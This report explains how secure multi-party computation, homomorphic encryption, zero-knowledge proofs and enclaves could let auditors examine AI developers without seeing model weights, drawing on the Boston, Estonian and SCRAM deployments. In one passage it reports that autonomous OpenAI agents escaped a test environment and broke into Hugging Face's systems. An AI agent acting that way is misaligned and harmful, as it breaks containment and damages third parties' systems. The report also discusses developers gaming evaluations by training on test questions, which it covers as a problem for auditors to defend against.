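# Auditing AI developers without seeing their weights: what secure computation can answer

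## What a confidential audit is and the cryptography it uses

A confidential audit is an inspection in which the auditor learns the answer to an agreed question about private data without seeing the data. It uses secure computation, a branch of cryptography that began in 1982, when the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could learn which of them is richer without revealing how much they own. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes the next twenty years as mostly theory. Algorithms and computers became fast enough for real use only in the 2000s. Since then, Boston employers have used secure computation to compare pay, and Estonian researchers have used it to match tax records with student records. Some researchers now want to apply the same methods to AI developers.

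### Secrets on both sides

A developer's most valuable secret is its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and add that governments increasingly treat the weights as a matter of national security. Training data is also sensitive, because it is expensive to assemble, may contain personal information that the developer cannot legally share, and may contain evidence for a copyright suit. Developers also hide how their safeguards work, because describing them helps people get around them.

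Even a customer's access to a model reveals some information about it. Customers use an API, an interface that sends their questions to the developer's machines and returns the answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite work in which outsiders used only an API to infer a model's characteristics, extract training data and train imitations. Developers therefore limit what they show outsiders. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report.

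Auditors may also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer trains on the questions, deliberately or by accident, the score measures memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of such leakage for about half of 31 models. Some question sets, such as those on cyberattacks, are dangerous in themselves. An auditor may also want to hide the test method, because a developer that knows less about it would probably find it harder to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen cars whose software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and speed, and cut back the emission controls whenever no test was running.

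The usual arrangements protect at most one side. If the auditor tests through the API, it sends its questions to the developer's machines in readable form. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the auditor can't check. If the auditor takes a copy of the weights instead, the developer bears the risk. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights to keep test questions secret. Bucknall and colleagues call this the problem of mutual privacy, and others call it mutual secrecy.

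The traditional solution is an intermediary whom both sides trust with all the confidential information. This needs no new technology, but both sides have to accept the same intermediary, and someone then has to oversee it. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, because each additional overseer knows more than the last and could misuse that knowledge.

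A confidential audit is meant to replace the intermediary. It has to answer an agreed question correctly and reveal nothing else. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the workflow of OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for such audits. A researcher proposes a question, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives the answer. In every deployment Beers and Toner knew of, the owner could refuse. Only a law or a contract can require a developer to answer, though cryptography can make it safe to do so.

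The choice of cryptographic tool also depends on the audit question. A white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted with approval by Schneier (2025) in *NCSC Guidance on “Advanced Cryptography”*, advises starting with a clear statement of the problem rather than picking a technique and then looking for a use for it.

### Adding numbers that nobody sees

Suppose developers A, B and C run 12, 30 and 7 thousand AI chips. An auditor wants the total, but no developer will disclose its own figure. Three servers, each controlled by a different organisation, will compute the total. All arithmetic is modulo 100, which for positive numbers means keeping only the last two digits, so 212 becomes 12.

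Developer A picks two random numbers between 0 and 99, here 45 and 80. It then chooses a third, 87, so that all three add up to its secret, 12, modulo 100 (45 + 80 + 87 = 212). Cryptographers call these numbers shares and the technique secret sharing. Developers B and C split their figures in the same way, and each developer sends one share to each server.

| | Secret | To Server 1 | To Server 2 | To Server 3 |
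|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 12 | 45 | 80 | 87 |
| Developer B | 30 | 61 | 5 | 64 |
| Developer C | 7 | 90 | 33 | 84 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 49 | 96 | 18 | 35 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes the result. The published numbers, 96, 18 and 35, sum to 149, which is 49 modulo 100, and 49 is the true total of 12, 30 and 7. (The modulus must be larger than any possible total, or a true total of 149 would also come out as 49. Real systems use far larger moduli.)

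Server 1 holds the number 45 from developer A. Developer A drew it at random and would have drawn it with the same probability, one in a hundred, whatever its secret was, so the number is no evidence about the secret. Developer A calculated Server 3's number, 87, by subtracting a random amount from 12, so that number is just as random and is no evidence either. Even if the operators of Servers 1 and 2 combined their shares, 45 and 80, they would learn nothing about the secret, however much computing power they had, because every secret from 0 to 99 fits those two shares. If the secret were 50, the missing share would be 25; since it is 12, the missing share is 87.

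Evans and colleagues define this property as perfect privacy. A secret-sharing scheme has it if, for any two possible secrets *a* and *b*, any set of shares too small to rebuild the secret is equally likely to arise from either. The example requires all three shares to rebuild a secret, but other schemes require fewer. The number required determines how many operators would have to collude to break the secrecy.

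This procedure is a small example of secure multi-party computation (MPC), a protocol that lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. The data owners can run the protocol among themselves or, as here, send shares to servers that run it for them.

### Why multiplication costs more

The servers can add secrets, or multiply a secret by a publicly known number, without communicating, because each server computes on its own shares. Multiplying two secrets is harder. Suppose the secrets are *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ and *y* = *y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃, where Server *i* holds *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ. The product *xy* has nine terms. Server 1 can compute *x*₁*y*₁ from its own shares, but *x*₁*y*₂ also requires a share from Server 2. Six of the nine terms combine shares from different servers like this. If the servers exchanged those shares directly, they would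 expose the secrets.

Donald Beaver found an economical way round this in 1992, and Evans and colleagues set it out. Before the audit begins, the servers obtain shares of two random numbers *a* and *b* and of their product *c* = *ab*, none of which any server knows in full. To multiply *x* by *y*, the servers subtract their shares and publish the two differences *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*. These reveal nothing, because *a* and *b* are random and mask the secrets. Then

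*xy* = (*d* + *a*)(*e* + *b*) = *de* + *db* + *ea* + *c*.

The values *d* and *e* are public, and the servers hold shares of *a*, *b* and *c*. The right-hand side therefore contains only sums and multiplications by public numbers, so each server can compute its share of the answer alone.

For example, if *x* = 12, *y* = 7, *a* = 58 and *b* = 91, then *c* is 78 modulo 100. The servers publish *d* = 54 and *e* = 16. Modulo 100, the four terms are 64, 14, 28 and 78. They add up to 184, which is 84 modulo 100, the product of 12 and 7.

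Every such multiplication uses up a fresh set of *a*, *b* and *c* and requires each server to send two numbers to the others. A multiplication that depends on the result of an earlier one has to wait for it. Any calculation of fixed size can be built from additions and multiplications, including a check of whether a figure exceeds a limit, so in principle MPC can answer any question that a computer could answer from the data. The obstacle is the time and communication that multiplications require. Adding up chip counts involves no multiplication of secrets, but a large language model performs billions of multiplications to produce a single word. Fairplay, the first notable general-purpose system, took over seven seconds in 2004 to find the median of two lists of ten numbers each. Evans and colleagues estimate that protocols have since become more than 100,000 times faster.

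With only two parties, such as an auditor and a developer, Yao's garbled circuits avoid the long chain of messages. One party encrypts a small lookup table for each logical step of the calculation. The other receives keys that open exactly one row of each table, so it can complete the calculation without knowing what any intermediate value represents.

### Calculating on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption reduces the number of messages the parties must exchange but requires heavy computation. With ordinary encryption, anyone who wants to compute on data must decrypt it first. A homomorphic scheme adds an operation, Eval, that works directly on the encrypted text. *Fully-Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, defines this property as Dec(Eval(*c*, *f*)) = *f*(*m*), where *c* = Enc(*m*). Decrypting the processed text therefore gives the function *f*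 applied to the original message *m*. "Fully" homomorphic schemes allow any computable *f*. Researchers proposed the idea in 1978, and Craig Gentry published the first scheme that achieved it in 2009.

With homomorphic encryption, an auditor could encrypt the test questions and send them to the developer, who would run its model on them and return encrypted answers that only the auditor can read. This keeps the questions secret without the weights leaving the developer. But the auditor has to trust that the developer ran the right model, because the decrypted answers don't show which model produced them. If other people's data is encrypted under the same key, they must trust the key's holder, who can decrypt their inputs as easily as the result. Bluemke and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, whereas multi-party computation (MPC)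 needs less computation but more communication between the parties.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Two further tools together solve the problem of a developer quietly running a different model. The simpler one is the commitment, a short published value that ties the owner to a piece of data without revealing it. In a standard recipe from Evans and colleagues, the owner takes the data *x*, attaches a random number *r*, and publishes *y* = H(*x*, *r*). H is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string and that nobody knows how to reverse. The owner can later reveal *x* and *r*, and anyone can recompute *y* and check that it matches.

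The value *y* hides the data until the owner reveals it. It also binds the owner, who cannot feasibly find different data that gives the same *y*. The random number matters when the data is easy to guess. Without it, a rival who knew that a developer's figure lay between 0 and 99 could hash all hundred candidates and see which one matched. The scheme requires trust only in the hash function. A commitment shows that the data has not changed since the owner fixed it, but not that the data was true at that time.

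A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove something about a model's weights without revealing them. The prover holds a secret *x*, and everyone knows a test C. The prover convinces a verifier that it knows an *x* that passes C, without revealing anything else about *x*. In an audit, *x* is the weights, and C can check both that they match the published commitment and that a model with those weights gives a particular answer to a particular question. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) sketches such an audit for a financial institution with a proprietary credit-risk model. The proof establishes that the declared model computed the scores from approved data. The audit ends in "compliant" or "non compliant", and the model's parameters remain hidden.

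The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, but does have to trust the mathematics and the choice of C, since a valid proof about the wrong test is useless. NIST mentions that parties in MPC can also use these proofs to show each other that they are following the protocol. The proofs protect only the prover's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues examined two proposals for auditing models with zero-knowledge proofs and found that both let the developer see the whole audit, so the auditor's questions would need some other protection.

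### Secure enclaves

An enclave protects both sides with hardware. It is a part of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, using keys that the machine's operator cannot read. The auditor sends in the questions, the developer sends in the weights, and a program that both have approved runs on the decrypted data inside. Enclaves are much faster than purely mathematical methods because they compute on decrypted data. The enclave outputs the result and an attestation, which is a signed statement from the hardware identifying the software the enclave is running. The signing key derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Both parties check the attestation against the program they agreed on before they release any data.

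Trask and colleagues explain the idea with Yao's millionaires' problem. One millionaire starts an enclave with a short public program that takes in two bank balances, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both millionaires check the attestation before sending their balances. Trask and colleagues also used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions.

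This approach is faster, but it requires users to trust more things. They must trust that the approved program has no flaw that could leak data, that the manufacturer keeps its keys safe, and that the manufacturer and the machine's operator do not work together against them. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this falls short of a system that requires no trust. Whether it is good enough depends on who operates the machine and what they stand to gain.

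### What "secure" means

Cryptographers define security by comparing a real protocol with an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy third party. Everyone privately sends this third party their inputs, and it computes the agreed function and returns only the result. The real protocol counts as secure if an attacker can achieve nothing more against it than they could if the third party did the computation. Evans and colleagues reject the alternative of listing everything that must not happen, such as a party learning another's input or falsifying the result, because nobody could tell when the list was complete.

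Cryptographers prove that a protocol meets the standard by showing that somebody who knows only what the helper would have disclosed could forge a convincing record of the protocol. In the chip count, the operator of Server 1 ends up with 45, 61 and 90 from the developers, 18 and 35 from the other servers, and the total of 49. A forger who knew only the total could draw random numbers for the three developers' shares and for Server 2, then choose Server 3's number so that the total comes to 49. Forged records follow the same distribution as real ones, so a real record contains no information about the secrets beyond the total.

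This argument assumes that the operator of Server 1 is semi-honest, meaning it follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should. A malicious operator could publish 97 instead of 96, making the total 50, and nobody would notice. Protocols that withstand malicious parties add checks, which require extra computation. Even these protocols usually provide only what Evans and colleagues call security with abort, under which a cheating party may obtain the result first and then stop the protocol before the honest parties receive it.

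Like the trusted helper, a secure protocol computes on whatever it receives, so it cannot guarantee that the inputs are true. If developer A reports 2 thousand chips instead of 12 thousand, both will output 39 thousand. Bluemke and colleagues therefore treat "input verification" as a separate task from "input privacy". Evidence that a figure is true must come from elsewhere, such as a chip supplier's signature on its sales records.

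The helper will announce an answer even if it reveals a secret. Developers A and B, for example, can add their own figures together and subtract the result from the total of 49 to learn that developer C's figure is 7. The protocol has worked correctly, but the question allowed the leak. Bluemke and colleagues call protection against this "output privacy". Its main technical tool, differential privacy, limits how much anyone can infer about a single record from a published result. The surest protection is to consider each question before approving it, because an auditor could ask for a model's weights one at a time and secure computation would deliver every one of them correctly, while keeping them secret from everybody else.

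## Confidential audits already run on pay, tax, company losses and algorithms

The Boston pay comparison, the Estonian study of tax and student records, and a project that combined data on American companies' losses from cyberattacks all produced results from real confidential data. Two other projects were only demonstrated. Estonia's tax board evaluated a system for detecting tax fraud but did not adopt it, and a US government team has shown how to check whether an algorithm works worse for some groups than for others.

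### Boston's wage gap

Since 2013, Boston's city government has wanted to measure pay gaps by gender and race. Census figures were too coarse and were self-reported, so the city wanted payroll data. It commissioned the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the mayor's office and local employers. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) reports that employers pledged to contribute salary totals every two years but then held back, because they feared lawsuits and commercial harm if the data got out. Possible intermediaries feared lawsuits too. Boston University, which already worked with the city, proposed MPC.

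The protocol is a two-server version of the chip count described earlier, and Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains how it works. Each company adds a huge random number, or mask, to each of its pay totals. It sends the masked total to the university's server and the mask to an independent third party. The third party adds up everyone's masks and passes on only the sum. With three invented companies and small masks, the calculation for women's pay looks like this:

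| | Women's pay ($ thousand) | Mask | Masked total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 400 | 7,310 | 7,710 |
| Company B | 250 | 2,945 | 3,195 |
| Company C | 350 | 5,120 | 5,470 |
| Sum | 1,000 | 15,375 | 16,375 |

The university sees the right-hand column and the number 15,375. It subtracts one sum from the other and gets 1,000, the true total, without learning what any company pays. The third party sees only random numbers. If the companies add up their headcounts in the same way, anyone can divide the published pay totals by the headcounts to get average pay for women and for men.

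Secrecy depends on the two holders not combining their columns. Himmelsbach and colleagues identify the holders as the university and the council, whose reputations and legal liability discourage collusion. The university chose a semi-honest protocol partly because business leaders could understand it.

The university also designed the system for people with no technical training. Employers fill in an Excel spreadsheet and submit it through a web browser. A session usually stays open for two weeks, and employers can log in at any time to replace a spreadsheet that contains a mistake. Only the university's server has to stay online throughout.

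Adding up these numbers takes a computer very little work, and Himmelsbach and colleagues found that the main expense was people's time. The project took two years to go from idea to deployment, largely because the university had to explain the method to wary companies and make it easy to use. The university also supplied its software engineers at a reduced price. Maintenance has been cheap since then, but the council must decide on its questions before a session opens, because a new indicator requires new code and nobody can add one midway.

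The council's page, *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*, gives the sizes of the first four rounds below. The 2025 figures come from Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026).

| Report | Employers | Employees | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 69 | 112,600 | $11 billion |
| 2017 | 114 | 166,000 | $15 billion |
| 2019 | 123 | 140,000 | $12.2 billion |
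| 2021 | 134 | 156,000 | $17.4 billion |
| 2025 | 101 | 125,000 | not given |

Between the 2023 and 2025 rounds, the gender gap in base pay fell from 21 cents on the dollar to 12. With performance pay and other cash included, it fell from 30 cents to 18. The racial gap grew from 27 cents to 31. The gender gap narrowed because men's pay fell while women's stayed fairly stable. Men's average performance pay fell 40%. Neha Gondal, the sociologist who analysed the figures, said the data could not explain why men's pay had fallen.

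Participation is voluntary, and the 2025 round covered about 11% of the area's employees. Some of the change could therefore come from different employers taking part. A researcher with the payroll files could test this by comparing only the employers that took part in both years. In the Boston system, somebody would have to plan that comparison in advance and write the code for it.

In return for its data, each employer can privately see how it ranks against the others, without learning who they are. The university has since adapted the system for Boston's chamber of commerce, which used it in 2018 to measure how much companies spend with local minority-owned businesses.

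Massachusetts is now extending the approach statewide and making participation compulsory. The 2024 Frances Perkins Workplace Equity Act requires employers with 100 or more employees to submit pay data, and the state will publish totals from it. The state chose Boston University to build the platform, and they presented it together on 30 May 2025 alongside the first Massachusetts Workforce Data Report.

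The university's own accounts differ on how much the platform was doing by then. *From Data to Policy* (2025) credits it with producing the report and calls it the backbone of the state's mandate. The more cautious article on the BU data platform describes the report as an analysis of who works where, and says that the wage reports were still in progress and that the technology would be deployed across the state "soon". The cautious account is more specific and probably closer to the truth. If so, the May 2025 launch did not yet include a statewide audit of pay.

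The legal obligation still matters as a precedent. Large employers in Massachusetts must take part in the pay audit, whereas in Boston they can decline, as the owners of AI systems could in the deployments Beers and Toner knew of.

### Looking for tax fraud in invoices that nobody can read

Estonia's tax project was more difficult because its purpose was to find companies that lie. A company pays value-added tax (VAT) on the difference between its sales and its purchases, so it can cut its bill by hiding sales or inventing purchases. In 2013 the tax board put the loss at more than €220 million a year. It estimated that checking one year's risky transactions with its existing methods would take 11 years.

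The government proposed a law requiring companies to declare their invoices for every trading partner with whom they did more than €1,000 of business in a month. The board could then compare each seller's declaration with the buyer's. Companies objected to the extra work and the risk of leaks. The Estonian Traders Association pointed out that tax officials often changed jobs, and that one of them could take a copy of the database to the private sector. In December 2013 the president blocked the law, partly because it would create a database "containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets".

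Researchers at Cybernetica, the company behind an MPC system called Sharemind, saw a way to answer that objection. *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*, by Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, describes the prototype they built with the board's help. A company's software would split every invoice figure into three shares and send one to each of three servers. The tax board, the traders' association and a state agency that maintains official registers would each run one server. The board would see only risk scores, and could then request the detailed records of companies that scored badly.

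The prototype applied three tests to the hidden figures:

- For each pair of trading partners, it added up what the seller said it had sold to the buyer and what the buyer said it had bought. If the buyer's figure was higher, the system flagged the buyer.
- It compared each company's itemised sales with the total sales on its main tax return. If the invoices covered less than a set share of the total, such as 30%, the company had probably left some out.
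- It also flagged the trading partners of any company that the other tests had flagged.

Cybernetica's *Easily Discover Tax and VAT Fraud with Sharemind Technologies* gives an example in which company A declares €10,000 in sales to company B, but B declares €20,000 in purchases from A. One of the declarations must be wrong. The first test flags B, although A may have hidden half its sales. The third test then flags A as well.

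Developers who knew Sharemind but had no special training in cryptography did the work in 3.5 person-months. They tested the system on invented data for up to 2,000 companies, using three servers on a fast local network. From these tests they estimated that about €20,000 of hardware could process a month of the whole country's data, 50 million transactions from 80,000 companies, in ten days. They were extrapolating to forty times as many companies as they had tested, so the real figure could be quite different. The network seemed to be the bottleneck, and the researchers thought better algorithms and hardware use could make the system ten times faster.

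The tax board's staff accepted that MPC protected the data better than anything else available. They were worried about the ten-day processing time, since they processed the existing VAT returns in three days, but not about the price of the hardware. Their risk analysts objected more fundamentally that everyone running a server in an efficient MPC system has to know what it is computing, and the board had always kept its fraud tests secret. With the traders' association running a server, the taxpayers' representatives would learn what triggered an investigation. An auditor that wants to hide its methods from AI developers would have the same problem if the developers ran some of the servers.

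Meanwhile, parliament revised the law to give companies more time to adapt, and the president allowed it to become law. The tax board went ahead with an unencrypted system, planned for late 2014, and said it would consider MPC for future projects. Cybernetica later gave a different reason for the excessive cost, saying that buying, running and administering the hardware in the public sector made such a system too expensive for its benefits, and that rented cloud servers could solve this. Cybernetica sells the product, so it had an interest in presenting the obstacle as a procurement problem. The paper it wrote when the tax board's experience was still recent gives more weight to the analysts' objection.

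### Linking ten million tax records to student records

In its next large project, Cybernetica studied dropout among computing students in Estonia, a subject that threatened nobody. Of the students who enrolled between 2006 and 2012, 43% had quit by the end of 2012. Universities suspected that employers were hiring them before they could finish. The education ministry had records of who had graduated and the tax board had records of who had worked, but privacy and tax secrecy laws made it very hard to combine them.

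In 2015, Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues used MPC to combine education and tax records (*Students and Taxes*, 2016). An association of universities and technology companies commissioned the study, and the research centre CentAR designed it and received the results. Cybernetica, the finance ministry's IT centre and the state's information systems authority ran the servers. The education ministry contributed 623,361 records and the tax authority contributed 10,495,760. Each split its data into shares before any of it left its own computers.

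Most of the work went into turning the raw records into a usable table. The tax data had a separate row for each source of income in each month, for example, and the researchers needed each person's average pay per year. The servers therefore had to find the rows that belonged to the same person without learning who that person was. They did this in four steps:

1. They secretly shuffled all the rows, so that nobody could trace a row back to its original position.
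2. They encrypted each identifier inside the protocol, without revealing the original.
3. They published the encrypted identifiers. Rows with matching ones belonged together.
4. They added up or averaged the hidden pay figures within each group.

This reveals how many groups there are and how many rows each contains, but the shuffle prevents anyone from linking a group to the original records.

The researchers also wanted to compare students by year of study instead of calendar year. This meant shifting each student's pay history by a different number of columns without revealing that number to any server. Because the servers had no access to how long each student had studied, they gave every student enough columns for the longest possible case, and most of those columns stayed empty.

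Before the study, Cybernetica had run the same steps in its laboratory on a larger set of invented data, with 16.2 million tax records. The real run took more than six times as long:

| Step | Laboratory, invented data | Real data over the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Group the education records | 25 min | 2 h |
| Add up monthly income | 18 h 10 min | 221 h 55 min |
| Average income by year | 1 h 55 min | 15 h 14 min |
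| Join the two sets of records | 32 min | 4 h 15 min |
| Arrange pay by year of study | 39 h 3 min | 141 h 11 min |
| Total | 60 h 5 min | 384 h 35 min |

The real run was therefore about ten times slower per tax record. The servers were in different places and had to exchange messages for each small group of rows, so network delays added up. Two of the three servers also had only two processor cores each. Bogdanov and colleagues thought that handling more groups in parallel could make the slowest steps up to ten times faster. Even at this speed, 16 days of computing is acceptable for a study that nobody needs to repeat every week.

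The calendar time was much longer. The data went in at the beginning of March 2015, and the table was ready on 17 June. Part of the delay came from an unreliable connection on the analysts' side. Whenever it dropped during a calculation, the servers stopped accepting new connections, and all three organisations had to restart their servers. This happened about 25 times, and a restart could take a whole working day.

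Mistakes also wasted a lot of time, because the analysts couldn't look at the data to see what had gone wrong. People often had one of two kinds of income and a blank for the other. The software treated a number plus a blank as a blank, so most students seemed to have no income. Correcting this took about six days of computing. An analyst then ran the old version of the program by accident, which wasted more than eight more days. Another mistake mixed up the codes for students who had graduated and students who had quit. The resulting graphs looked plausible, so nobody noticed until late in the study. The servers shut down on the agreed date before the analysts could redo every graph, so they left some out of the final report.

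Persuading the authorities took months. The finance ministry's IT centre reviewed the source code and tested the software, but it had no cryptographers, so it relied on published peer review for the security of the protocols. Estonia's data protection authority concluded that the study needed no permission, because it would release only statistical summaries and so did not count as processing personal data. Researchers at the University of Göttingen later reached the same conclusion about this study in a legal analysis, but warned that each new study would need its own check. The education ministry did expose personal data in one step, when it sent the tax board a list of the students' identity numbers, under a separate contract, to avoid loading every taxpayer's records.

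CentAR also ran the study using conventional anonymisation, which allows a rare direct comparison with MPC. MPC kept everyone in the sample, while anonymisation removed anyone who did not share their educational characteristics with at least two other people. This removed 10% to 30% of the sample, depending on the group, and shifted estimates of how many students worked by 4% to 13%. Applying the same rule to the tax data too would have removed 84% to 97% of the sample.

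The results only weakly supported the universities' suspicion. Only about 20% of computing students graduated in the period studied, but bachelor's students in computing worked no more than those in other subjects. Master's students in computing did work more than their peers.

### Pooling losses from cyberattacks

Companies rarely disclose what a cyberattack cost them or which of their defences failed. *SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) presented Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement, an MIT platform for adding up these losses confidentially. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, seven firms with 50 incidents between them took part in the first trial. *Mind the Gap* (Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues) gives the number of firms as six, and Reynolds helped build the platform. The firms averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion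 in annual revenue.

SCRAM uses homomorphic encryption. Each firm fills in a spreadsheet, encrypts it and sends it to a central server. The server adds the encrypted numbers cell by cell, which gives the encrypted totals. If firm *i* enters *x*ᵢ in a cell, the server computes

Enc(*x*₁) + Enc(*x*₂) + … + Enc(*x*ₙ) = Enc(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ),

where the plus signs on the left stand for the scheme's own way of adding encrypted numbers. According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, each participant has to unlock the result separately, using its own key. The firms therefore don't have to trust a single key holder, but any one of them can block the answer by refusing to cooperate.

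Addition alone can also show how losses are distributed. The firms divide losses into bands, and for each incident they enter a 1 in the band it falls into and a 0 in the others. With bands of $1,000–5,000, $5,000–50,000, $50,000–500,000, $500,000–5 million and above, a loss of $200,000 becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Adding up all the firms' entries gives the number of incidents in each band. Averages also need division, but anyone can do that once the totals are public.

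In the first trial, three kinds of failure had each cost the firms more than $1 million in total: failures to stop malware, communication over unauthorised network ports, and poor management of system activity logs. Yet every firm had said it blocked unauthorised ports. Daniel Weitzner, one of the researchers, took this as evidence that even well-understood defences can fail. Some firms may instead have overstated their defences, and the totals can't show whether they did. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) also reports that one firm had formatted its data wrongly.

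A later round involved 25 firms, with combined revenue of $23 billion, from one industry's group for sharing security information. The firms rated themselves on 22 security measures and reported their losses from January 2021 to June 2023. Reynolds and colleagues used the totals to estimate that a firm with average defences would lose about $145,000 in an incident, and one with defences 30% below average about $779,000. These estimates are rough, because the results didn't show how many incidents fell into each loss band, and for one model the researchers assumed a split they had seen in other sectors. The firms had expected larger losses, and several suggested that the group had attracted companies with unusually good security.

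In *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking*, Baral, Reynolds and colleagues used SCRAM to collect data from 83 municipalities. Weitzner's 2024 lecture slides, *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*, put a municipality's yearly chance of an incident at 1.6% and the average loss at $157,688, which makes an expected loss of about $2,500 a year. Weitzner proposes that organisations be protected from legal liability if they set aside enough to cover their expected losses, calculated from figures like these. That would give participants an incentive to under-report their losses, since doing so could lower the amount they had to set aside.

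The totals can also reveal information about individual firms. In the round with 25 firms, Reynolds and colleagues list 161 results, including how many times each security measure failed and the cost attributed to each. If a measure failed only once, the cost listed beside it comes from a single firm's incident, and other results can narrow down which firm that was. Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, treats the results as a set of equations and shows that solving them together can reveal sensitive information about individual participants.

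Adding random noise to the results is the standard remedy, but it works badly with few participants, because noise large enough to hide one firm also distorts the total. Magrefty proposes two alternatives for small groups. In one, firms answer yes-or-no questions with a known chance of giving a random answer, which makes individual answers unreliable but still gives a reliable overall proportion. The other groups similar values into clusters and reports a summary of each. Small numbers would be a bigger problem in an audit of the leading AI developers, since there are far fewer than 25 of them.

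### Checking an algorithm for unequal treatment

Boston's employers already know their employees' sex and race, but a company checking whether its algorithm makes more mistakes about one racial group often doesn't know its users' race and may not want to collect it. Someone else, such as a government agency, may have that information but be unable to share it.

xD's *Privacy-Preserving Model Auditing* demonstrates a solution. xD is a technology team within the US government, and its demonstration uses an open-source protocol called Private Join and Compute to calculate a model's performance for each group without either side revealing individual data. Protocols of this kind match people on two lists and add up numbers attached to the matches. To compare groups, the two sides can run the protocol once for each group:

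1. The agency encrypts the identifiers of everyone in the group and sends them to the company. The company encrypts them a second time, shuffles them and sends them back.
2. The company encrypts its own users' identifiers and sends them to the agency. Beside each one it puts an encrypted 1 if the model was right about that person, or an encrypted 0 if it was wrong. The agency encrypts these identifiers a second time.
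3. The agency counts the identifiers that now appear on both lists. It adds up the encrypted ones and zeros that go with them, and the company decrypts the total.

This requires encryption that gives the same result whichever side encrypts first. Raising a number to a secret power has this property. Suppose an identifier is the number 4, the agency's secret power is 3, the company's is 5, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. If the agency goes first, 4 becomes 18 and then 3. If the company goes first, 4 becomes 12 and then 3. A person on both lists therefore produces matching numbers, but because of the shuffle the agency can't tell which of its people matched. Real systems use enormous numbers so that nobody can work out the powers.

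If the protocol finds 400 matches in one group, with 360 correct results, the model is right 90% of the time for that group. If it finds 250 in another, with 200 correct, the figure is 80%. The calculation uses only counting and addition, however complicated the model is, because the company runs the model beforehand in the ordinary way. But this also means that a company with an embarrassing result could change some zeros to ones, and the protocol would count them. Small groups are also a problem, because the result for a group with one match reveals exactly how the model did on that person.

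xD offers this as a demonstration, with code for others to try. Unlike the Boston and Estonian projects, it has not produced findings about a system in use.

### What the working systems have in common

The three projects that produced findings computed sums, counts and averages. Even Estonia's, the most complicated, mostly sorted records into groups and added them up. Computing time depended less on the arithmetic than on the number of records and the messages between servers. Boston's project easily added up a few totals per employer, while Estonia's took 16 days to process eleven million records.

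The data also came in fixed formats. Boston and SCRAM gave every participant the same spreadsheet, and the Estonian agencies exported tables from their existing databases. Each cell therefore had a meaning set in advance, which matters more than usual when nobody can open the file to check.

None of the projects needed many organisations to run servers. Boston split its data between two holders, Estonia used three servers, and SCRAM used one server along with the firms' keys. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* notes that the amount of communication usually limits MPC to three or four parties. Many more organisations can contribute data, as Boston's employers do.

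Each project also had an organisation that could bring the participants together. In Boston, employers had already made a pledge to a council, and the later SCRAM round worked through an existing industry group. In Estonia, Cybernetica spent months arranging contracts in which the server operators promised not to collude. Good cryptography does not replace this kind of support. Bogdanov and colleagues mention that computer scientists met resistance when they tried to introduce MPC into an American survey of computing departments in 2004, although that audience should have been easier to convince than most.

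Few of the participants had much reason to lie. The Estonian ministry and tax board had no obvious stake in whether students worked. Boston's employers and the SCRAM firms joined voluntarily, no published figure named them, and false data would have spoiled the comparisons they wanted. A Boston employer may publicise a good ranking, which gives it a weak reason to misreport. The exception was the VAT prototype, which was meant to find liars among 80,000 companies, about 9,700 of which the tax board already suspected. The prototype never ran on real declarations, but it might have caught liars because every sale also appears in the buyer's records, so a company would need its trading partner to tell the same lie.

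## Who must not collude

Boston's payroll figures stay secret only as long as the university and the council keep their columns of numbers apart. Every MPC protocol that splits data between servers has a similar limit, called the corruption threshold, which is the largest number of parties that can collude without breaking the protocol's guarantees. It makes no difference whether two operators struck a deal, an employee copied the files or a hacker broke into both machines, because in each case somebody holds shares that were supposed to stay separate.

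### How many servers it takes

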